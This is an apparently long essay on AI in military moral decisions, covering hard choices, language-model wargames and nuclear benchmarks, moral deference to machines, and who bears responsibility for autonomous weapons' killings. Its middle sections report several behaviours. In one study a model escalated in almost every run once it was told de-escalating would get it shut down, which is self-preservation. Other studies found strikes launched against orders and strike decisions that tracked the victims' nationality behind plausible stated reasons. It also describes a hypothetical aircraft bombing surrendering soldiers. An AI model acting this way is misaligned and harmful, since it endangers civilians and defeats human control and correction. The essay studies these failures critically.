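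Something has clearly gone wrong, but if the options were on a par on both days, each decision was permissible. Vagueness explains this better. The commander should have defended on Monday if the line is above 49 deaths, and should have withdrawn on Tuesday if it is below 55. Every possible line is above 49 or below 55, so at least one decision was wrong, even if nobody can say which.

Chang could reply that a commander who committed to sparing lives on Monday has a new reason to withdraw on Tuesday. Broome accepts that this would help but calls it only a partial solution. Chang allows people to drift, and a commander who drifted on Monday has no such reason. Even someone who has made commitments may still find the options too close to rank.

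The puzzle also supports automation. Two officers on successive shifts could easily make this pair of decisions, whereas software that applied one fixed threshold, whether 30, 55 or 80 deaths, never could.

An engineer could build the machine in the table whether Chang or Broome is right, because its three models are also three ways of making "better" precise. Chang and Broome disagree about what should happen once the machine reports a hard choice. Chang argues that if the choice were merely vague, anyone could settle it by arbitrarily making the concept more precise. That is harmless for "redder", but when officers decide what counts as "excessive" civilian harm, they decide who dies, and people may well want someone with authority to make that decision. Broome's argument therefore weakens the case for parity and for the special role of commitment, but it doesn't show that machines should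 settle these cases without human input.

### Committing at other people's expense

Most of Chang's examples are choices about the chooser's own life, such as a career or a marriage. If I commit to philosophy and it makes me poor, I bear most of the consequences. But if the commander commits to freedom, up to 50 people die, many of whom may have preferred occupation. The commander's act of will may give the commander a reason to defend the town, but it's hard to see how it gives those people a reason to accept their deaths. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that people affected by a robot's choices should perhaps have a say in them, and that seems just as true of a commander's choices.

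Someone who may die might even prefer a coin toss. Suppose two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, and their claims are on a par because one is younger and the other has waited longer. A doctor who commits to youth gives the older patient no chance, and the same will happen to the older patient each time a doctor makes that commitment. A coin toss gives both patients an equal chance, and a machine can run one as well as a person can.

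Unlike a coin, a doctor who commits to an option can say publicly what the hospital stands for, apply it to the next case and answer for it. Wang notes that randomising partly releases the decision-maker from accountability, because it breaks the link between the agent and the choice. Danaher, however, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good for an autonomous machine to leave no one responsible. That could appeal to a commander who would otherwise have to live with either 50 deaths or an occupied town.

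But these advantages come from having a public policy and someone who answers for it. They don't require a commitment in Chang's sense, and an elected council could provide them better than a commander acting alone. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that an individual's commitment is enough to settle a choice for other people, but it doesn't affect Chang's view of personal choices.

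Chang's own account of drifting raises another difficulty, because a machine that hands a hard choice to a person can't make that person commit to an option. A tired officer who is alerted to a hard choice at three in the morning may drift, picking whichever option is at the top of the screen. Chang considers drifting rational, but the army would gain no more from it here than from a coin toss. Goodman takes a harsher view of drifting when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt's judgement that the real moral issue in Nazi Germany lay with people who went along without conviction. If Goodman is right, an army that adopted Chang's proposal would need to give its officers enough time and information to commit to a choice.

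### When there is no time to ask

A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and probably dangerous. Wang expects the same problem with many military uses of AI, and concludes that keeping a human in the loop is not always feasible or desirable. For example, a missile that has lost radio contact can't consult anyone. Wang also points out that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them without expecting those programs to recognise hard choices.

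A rule that such a weapon must hold fire whenever its models disagree would settle every hard choice in favour of withdrawing. Holding fire is itself one of the options, and it may mean losing the town if the weapon is defending it.

People can still make the choice in advance, as they sometimes do in medicine. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers ruled out policies that were worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a policy, software can rank the patients for each new liver without a further human decision.

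Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that a robot's designers can commit on other people's behalf in this way. The designers may have no more authority to do so than one committee member has to make the committee's decisions before it meets. A commitment that settles one hard choice can also create others. If officers decide in advance to defend towns like this one even if it means losing up to 50 lives, they may still face a hard choice when withdrawing would also save a hospital.

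The first problem can be solved if the people who set the policy have the authority to do so, as a legislature or a transplant board might. The second is harder to avoid in war than in liver allocation, where cases resemble one another and policymakers can revise the rule when it produces bad results. For a weapon that can't contact its commanders, Chang's proposal works only if they can foresee the hard choices before launch, or keep the weapon away from places where such choices are likely.

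## Language models in simulated crises and moral dilemmas

Chang wants machines to hand hard choices to people. Much of that idea's appeal depends on people being better judges than machines, which may not remain true. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the most plausible rivals to human judges so far. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so nobody has to write moral rules into them as Arkin's team did for the ethical governor, and they can discuss almost any dilemma. Researchers have tested them by having them run imaginary countries in a crisis and by comparing their moral advice with people's.

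### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, in which language models governed eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day every country chose up to three actions, from trade talks and disarmament to a nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Another model then described the consequences. The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries. The researchers ran 150 simulations, ten for each model in each of three scenarios.

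No model significantly de-escalated in any scenario, and the models tended to build up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked anyone. Even the neutral scenario wasn't entirely peaceful, though, because the researchers had given the countries conflicting goals. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7 per cent. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that the training a base model receives afterwards does a lot to restrain it.

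Companies have since replaced all five models. A 2025 follow-up tested 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, and found similar behaviour. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders.

These experiments had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts, who played a crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams. The players first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon near Taiwan, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now replaced, simulated teams of players in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

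GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so the differences were not all towards war. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The models were much worse at reproducing the range of human opinion. Their simulated players hardly argued, and describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did, though real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably have played differently. A model that gives the typical expert's answer may be useful for many purposes, but in a contested trade-off it hides the disagreement that makes the question difficult. The designers had also built the game to have no best choice,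 so matching the experts did not make a model's choices right.

### Nuclear war in 95 per cent of games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and announced an intended action. They then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

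At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times after choosing a less extreme attack that was made worse by a random accident, which the game included to imitate the confusion of war. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

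The rules explain some of this. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Victory did not depend on how many people survived. A player trying to win therefore had a good reason to escalate, and a human player might have seen it too.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game that supports this explanation. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The two sides avoided war, even after the designers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the goals or the freely worded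 moves made their results differ from Payne's.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more of the blame on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies, and an army can rewrite a model's goals far more easily than it can change decades of writing on strategy.

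A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight models, five times each, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. On the questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models recommended threatening nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent.

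The gap between 2 and 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. If both players used nuclear weapons in 1.9 per cent of their decisions, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, and each decision was independent, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be 1 − 0.981³¹, or about 45 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure of the game and its rules. The calculation also shows why a low rate per decision is not very reassuring in a system that makes many decisions.

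The concern in this research is that language models will draft the options that leaders choose from. Nobody in it proposes letting a model launch nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of that decision. Simulations can show that a model will recommend a nuclear strike under some conditions, but not how often it would do so in a real crisis, because nobody knows which set of simulation rules resembles one. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions, so their results don't show that models judge worse than people.

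### Answers that change with the question

Researchers can check whether a model answers a question consistently even if they don't know the right answer. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Wording had a modest effect. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to recommend nuclear options.

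Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear policies, which a good adviser would take into account, rather than bias.

People are inconsistent too, like the bail judges whose decisions varied from day to day. A model's random variation is easier to deal with than a judge's, because an official can ask the model the same question 50 times and take the most common answer. But that won't help if the model is consistently influenced by something irrelevant.

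A model's decision can depend on the language it reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board-game scenario in which their country could destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Each model faced each version of the scenario 30 times. When the country was already certain to win, making the strike unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched it in 40 per cent of the runs in English and none of the runs in Japanese.

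Touchent then kept the scenario in Japanese or English and told the model which language to reason in. With an English scenario, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. In its Japanese reasoning, it often brought up the moral cost of killing millions. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. The language someone thinks in can't change whether it is right to destroy a defenceless country, so Sonnet's judgement was unreliable in at least one of the two languages. Newer versions have since replaced Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

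The problem has not gone away with newer models. In an informal test, Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models to lead a fictional country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. They could prevent this only by striking a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Most of the models usually struck, whoever the victims were. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave these answers:

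| Nationality of the civilians whom the strike would kill | Strikes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| American | 0 |
| Israeli | 3 |
| French | 13 |
| Fictional country | 21 |
| Russian | 26 |
| Chinese | 27 |
| Iranian | 27 |

The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of it. Sonnet never mentioned nationality in its explanations. When it led the United States against China, it argued that a strike was proportionate because it would kill no more people than it saved, but when it led China against the United States, it argued that the same numbers made a strike hard to justify. An officer who saw only one of these arguments would find it reasonable.

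Fitoussi also varied the number of enemy civilians. Claude and GPT always refused once the strike would kill three enemy civilians for each citizen it saved, whereas Grok still struck in 41 per cent of cases at a ratio of 30 to one. Claude and GPT behaved as if the weight *w* from the rocket example were about 1, and Grok as if it were above 10. Companies that train models differently therefore supply different values of *w*, whether or not they mean to.

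Another of Fitoussi's scenarios bears on Arkin's best argument for robots, that they have no need to protect themselves. It put an AI in charge of a naval incident in which nobody had been hurt, and all five models chose a diplomatic protest over mobilising the armed forces. Fitoussi then added that parliament would permanently shut the AI down if it chose de-escalation again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, even though this raised the risk of war to 10 per cent, while the other models almost always still chose the protest. A model that learned from human writing may behave like a person who fears for their position, even though it has no body to protect.

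### Better advice than an ethicist's?

The most favourable evidence for the models comes from everyday dilemmas. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

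An earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had a similar result. The Psychologist reports that 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations, one by a university undergraduate and one by GPT-4, and tended to rate GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. This was an easier comparison for the AI than the one with Appiah, because the human evaluations came from undergraduates.

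These experiments measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it was correct. The ratings are some evidence of its quality, because most people know something about morality and would notice terrible advice. But fluent, considerate writing can also get high ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni's experiment, attributes the preference to style. People also rate identical moral advice as more trustworthy when they believe it came from a person, so the ratings depend on more than content. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

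The two kinds of experiment also test different abilities. Someone who writes to a newspaper wants help thinking about a problem and can ignore the reply, whereas a commander who asks whether to bomb the rocket store needs a verdict, which will affect the people in the market. Dillion's raters might have rated Sonnet 5.5's arguments for and against striking equally highly. But if the victims' nationality doesn't matter and the question has a right answer, at least one of those arguments led to the wrong decision.

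### Should people defer to a better judge?

Suppose these faults disappear, and a machine judges moral questions more reliably than people. It recommends waiting until midnight, but the commander has read the same intelligence and still thinks it right to strike now. Few people would object if the commander trusted the machine's count of the shoppers, but many philosophers think trusting its moral verdict is different. They call this moral deference, which means acting on someone else's moral judgement without seeing for oneself why it is right.

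Their main argument is that acting well includes understanding the reasons for one's actions. A commander who waits only on a machine's advice has done the right thing, but can't explain the decision to the soldiers it puts at risk or apply the reasons to the next case, when the machine may be offline. Officers who defer for years may lose the ability to judge at all, just as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may never learn the roads.

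The shoppers could reply that they gain far more from a correct decision than from the commander's understanding. If the commander exercises moral judgement by overruling the machine and gets it wrong, the shoppers die. It may be reasonable to insist on working out for yourself whether to eat meat or how to treat your friends, since moral growth is part of living your own life. That is much harder to justify when your mistakes harm other people.

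Understanding can also protect the shoppers if it helps the commander notice when the machine is wrong. How much it protects them depends on how good people are at spotting such errors, and the bail judges who overrode an algorithm were mostly bad at it.

A commander can treat the machine's answer as a second opinion and look again when the two disagree. Suppose there are two options and one is right. The commander picks the right one 80 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 74 per cent of cases, and when they agree they will be right about 97 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the machine will be right about 69 per cent of the time, so the commander should usually defer to it if there is no time to think. If there is time, a second look is most worthwhile in these cases, which make up about a quarter of the total.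 The benefit would be smaller if the machine had learned from human writing to make the same mistakes as the commander.

Asking the machine for its reasons could also give the commander some understanding that simply deferring to it would not. But Sonnet's explanations show that a convincing argument may have little to do with what produced the verdict. The commander could still judge the argument on its merits, and could ask for the best opposing argument or repeat the question with the countries swapped.

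A policy of deferring to machines assumes that the commander knows which machine to trust. If Claude refuses a strike and Grok recommends it, the policy doesn't determine what to do. The commander could choose the model whose answers seem right, but would then be relying on the judgement that deference was supposed to replace.

### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Researchers can't check a machine's moral judgements against what later happens, which is how weather forecasters earn trust, so they need other ways to tell whether the machine is reliable.

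The easiest method is to compare a model's answers with people's, but it has a serious flaw. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. By this measure, a machine that was morally wiser than people would score worse than one that copied them. And where people disagree, as the experts did about acceptable civilian deaths, there is no single answer to predict.

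Clear cases avoid part of this difficulty. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war between six countries, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since replaced. The models could attack hospitals and refugee camps, and Drinkall counted such attacks as breaches of distinction. They could also attack bridges and power stations, which may be lawful targets depending on the circumstances. Gemini attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7 per cent. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so these attacks were a small share of the total, but no competent officer should order any.

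The models did not differ significantly in how often they attacked the bridges and power stations. A difference in the count alone wouldn't have shown which model was right, because that depends on what each attack would have achieved and whom it would have killed. Clear cases can therefore help rule out bad judges, but they can't show which of the remaining judges are good.

Consistency tests can show the minimum share of cases a model got wrong without settling which choice was right. Sonnet 5.5 gave 64 answers about American and Iranian victims. Assume that nationality makes no moral difference and that either striking or refusing is right in every case. If striking is right, the model was wrong in all 32 American cases and 5 of the Iranian ones, or 37 in total. If refusing is right, it was wrong in 27. It was therefore wrong in at least 42 per cent of these cases, while a coin toss would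 be wrong in about half.

If the two options are on a par, as Chang might say, no individual answer was wrong. The pattern would still be objectionable, because who died would depend on nationality.

A model can pass such tests by being consistently wrong. Several models in Touchent's study launched the needless strike nearly every time in every language. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

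Researchers could also test models on moral questions that people once disputed and now largely agree on. For example, they could train a model only on texts from a period when most writers accepted slavery, then ask it to examine the arguments and see whether it came to condemn slavery. If it did, that would be some evidence that a model can correct the moral errors of the people it learned from, though it might only have picked up the views of the few who objected at the time. Even then, the result would fall far short of showing that the model could judge how many shoppers' deaths would be justified to destroy a store of rockets, because there is no later agreement to check that answer against.

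## Sparrow's surrendering soldiers: who answers for a machine's killing

Even a machine with excellent moral judgement would sometimes kill people it should have spared. A court can try a soldier who does this. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom a court should try when a machine does it, found no fair answer, and concluded that armies should not use such machines.

### The case

In Sparrow's example, an uncrewed aircraft directed by sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine understood the situation and the likely consequences, and that it had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or meant to frighten the soldiers' comrades. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

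Sparrow has in mind a machine that learns from experience, revises its beliefs and acts on something like its own desires and values, which makes it more independent than one that only selects and attacks targets. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have done their work well. They may also have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. And a machine that learns will eventually make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
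- **The commander.** Armies prefer this answer, and already apply it to artillery: whoever orders the barrage answers for the shells that go astray. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its choices without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for them.
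- **The machine.** Sparrow holds that you can only be responsible if others could punish you. An army could lock the machine up or destroy it, but that would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be no better than sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it.

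Child soldiers present a similar problem. They make their own choices, so the adults who send them out don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future. The argument is then:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can typically bear responsibility, fairly, for the deaths it causes.
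2. Neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine can fairly bear responsibility for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. There is nobody else.
4. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical justification, since armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes.

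The second premise goes back to a 2004 paper on learning machines in general by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. As Danaher summarises it, people usually trace a machine's faults to whoever designed or operated it, because that person controlled how it worked. That is no longer possible when the machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, so society must either accept some harm for which nobody is responsible or give up learning machines. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) point out in *Artificial agents*, Matthias thought that society could not do without them. Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion about using them in war.

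### Does the commander really escape?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight, and nobody hesitates to hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for what those children did. Simpson and Müller accept that a child's crime can sometimes leave nobody fully responsible. Two ten-year-olds murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, they weren't responsible either. But Kony armed the children and led them into battle, and an army that arms a machine and sends it out is much more like him than like those parents.

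This is a good reply if launching the weapon was reckless, as giving a child a rifle always is. It is weaker if the commander had good reason to trust the machine. Suppose the aircraft accepted all 100,000 surrenders simulated in testing. A commander who then launches it takes a small risk for what may be a good reason. If it had instead attacked surrendering soldiers 500 times in testing, launching it would be reckless. In both cases the commander answers for knowingly taking the risk.

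That leaves a smaller gap than Sparrow describes. A pilot who bombs the column has committed a deliberate killing, but if the machine does it, the worst charge that fits the commander is recklessness, and nobody answers for the deliberate killing. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that it is also uncertain whether a person can be criminally accountable for an attack without knowing how the system would behave once activated.

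The responsibility gap might also close if the machine never chose to kill. Wood and Rebera deny that machines can "decide" or "choose" anything; they say machines only execute processes. If they are right, nobody deliberately killed the soldiers. The aircraft malfunctioned, and the case is closer to a stray shell than to a murder. Sparrow would presumably agree about such a machine, since the argument is about machines that choose in some stronger sense. But Sparrow admits that the nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious", which makes it a weak basis for excusing the commander.

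### Deaths that are nobody's fault

People already accept technologies that sometimes kill without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over it when it was marked for five, that person is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would take money that could do more good elsewhere.

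Simpson and Müller think regulators should set a standard of reliability for autonomous weapons and license only those that meet it. They would blame an engineer who builds below the standard, or a commander who uses the weapon outside its limits, for the resulting deaths. If everyone meets a properly set standard and the weapon still kills a civilian, they think nobody is to blame.

The obvious objection is that people choose to cross bridges, while civilians in a war have not agreed to any of this. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines makes its own side safer, perhaps at the civilians' expense. Simpson and Müller answer with a comparison of policies for a population of 20 million, partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman:

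| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice some for others | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

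Sacrificing some people causes fewer deaths than protecting everyone equally, but it is objectionable because it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Protecting everyone unequally makes no one more likely to die. Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons would be acceptable in this respect if they worked the same way, removing the risk to one side's soldiers while also reducing the risk to the other side's civilians. They add that the remaining risk must be as low as the technology allows.

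That depends on how armies use the weapons. If each strike is half as dangerous to civilians but the army carries out three times as many strikes, the risk to civilians rises by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make going to war too tempting, and they don't claim to have shown that using them is right all things considered.

Many wrongful deaths also go unpunished when human armies fight, partly because soldiers are often reluctant to report their comrades, as the survey Arkin cites showed. Suppose human troops would unlawfully kill 100 surrendering soldiers in a war, and courts would convict someone for 15 of those deaths. Suppose machines would instead kill 20, and no court could convict anyone. Using human troops would then leave 85 families without justice, compared with 20 if machines were used.

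Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. In the other 85 cases, a court could at least have convicted the culprit. That difference is real, but it's not obvious why it should matter more than 80 lives. Sparrow also can't argue that the threat of trial deters soldiers, because the figure of 100 already includes any such effect.

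### Too many people to blame

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. Kiener starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. The driver owes the parents an explanation and some acknowledgement of having run over their child.

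Kiener calls this strict answerability. You are answerable for harm if you caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if you did everything the duty required. When AI causes harm, many people usually meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol wrote software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes in fog, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because on this view sharing responsibility does not reduce it.

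In practice it's impossible to call everyone to account, and picking out a few people is arbitrary, so Kiener's solution is for someone to step forward. Kiener had already asked in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether people can take responsibility for such harm just by declaring it. If answerability already exists, the declaration only has to let others fairly hold that person answerable, not create responsibility from nothing.

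An army could ask for the declaration before launch, much as Arkin's operators tick a box to accept each obligation. That works if the person who signs can refuse. A lieutenant who signs because a general has already decided to use the weapon is a scapegoat. Danaher cites a similar worry about self-driving cars, whose users may be blamed for failures in a system they didn't design.

The commander's answer may still disappoint the families of the surrendering soldiers, who Sparrow says are entitled to know the reasons for the deaths. The commander can explain why the aircraft was there, and the engineers can explain how they trained it. But if the aircraft had its own reasons for bombing the column, none of them can say much to justify those reasons, and having more people answer questions wouldn't change that.

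### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. A gap is supposed to exist when blame is appropriate but there is nobody to blame. But if blame is appropriate, there must be a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So if there is nobody to blame, blame isn't appropriate and there is no gap. They also object to Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. They think a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and people don't see a responsibility gap when they can't blame a young child.

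This reply to Sparrow is too quick. Suppose a town sells its only fire engine and a house later burns down. On the night of the fire, nobody has a reason to send the engine, because that is impossible, but the town may still have been wrong to sell it. Similarly, Sparrow can accept that there is no reason to blame anyone after the bombing and still say that the army should not have chosen a weapon that would leave the families with no one to blame.

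But the fire engine also supports the more constructive part of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument, that the wrong usually happens earlier. They say an agent has a control gap when it has less control over what it causes than morality requires. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who crashes because of sudden sun glare may not, even if the crash is just as bad, because driving sober is an acceptable risk. The acceptable risk can differ between people and machines, and may be lower for machines.

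Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps before anyone uses the machine. They can do this through safety engineering, human control or regulation, or perhaps one day by giving the machine moral agency. An aircraft that will bomb surrendering soldiers to avoid guarding them has an enormous control gap. If the people who released it knew or should have known this, they are indirectly to blame for the deaths, as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he got into the car. This duty also protects the soldiers while they are still alive, which a search for someone to punish does not.

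### When nobody should be blamed

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever patient the doctor saves, a duty to the other goes unmet, and Danaher calls such choices tragic. Danaher follows Williams in saying that the duty doesn't disappear when someone decides against it. In this way, moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires. If you want both a summer in Aruba and a fellowship in New York, and go to Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Conflicts between beliefs are different, because if you think you got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you simply drop the false belief.

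People cope with tragic choices by pretending that they aren't tragic, by handing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the guilt. Handing them over usually just shifts the distress to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at horrifying material so that its users don't have to. A machine presumably feels no distress, so delegating to it could spare everyone, but only if people don't then blame whoever delegated the choice.

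This argument might help the commander who must choose between 50 deaths and an occupied town, but it doesn't apply to the surrendering soldiers, because bombing them was simply wrong. Danaher limits it to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to trust.

Critics fear that this is how powerful people will avoid blame. Danaher discusses Facebook, which let advertisers target antisemites and then pointed to the complexity of its algorithm, although it controlled the algorithm and made money from the advertisements. He answers that no responsibility is lost if nobody deserved blame for the choice to begin with. Whoever delegates a decision should also have to show openly, beforehand, that it really is tragic.

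That safeguard is essential, because the people who would escape blame have the strongest motive to call a choice tragic. An officer could call bombing the warehouse guard's home a tragic choice even though the army could have attacked the guard on the road. An outsider would need to see the options and how the machine weighed them to expose this. Yet Danaher also suggests that machines for tragic choices should sometimes be opaque, so that the trade-off is less painfully visible. An army that used an opaque machine couldn't credibly defend itself against the charge of evading blame.

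Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes several responsibility gaps, including having nobody to explain the harm publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation. A society could decide not to blame the commander of the town and still require an explanation and compensate the bereaved. This keeps most of what is humane in Danaher's proposal, though Danaher would go further and relieve people of the duty to choose. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed Danaher's article for Jotwell, expects to keep arguing for closing such gaps, but with more nuance.

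### Must a person consider the life they take?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if there were always someone to blame. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, said that letting machines decide when to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects". He and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that nobody should die in an attack unless another person has considered that life and decided to take it. This differs from the argument about acting for the right reasons because, on this view, the victim is wronged whatever the killer's motives.

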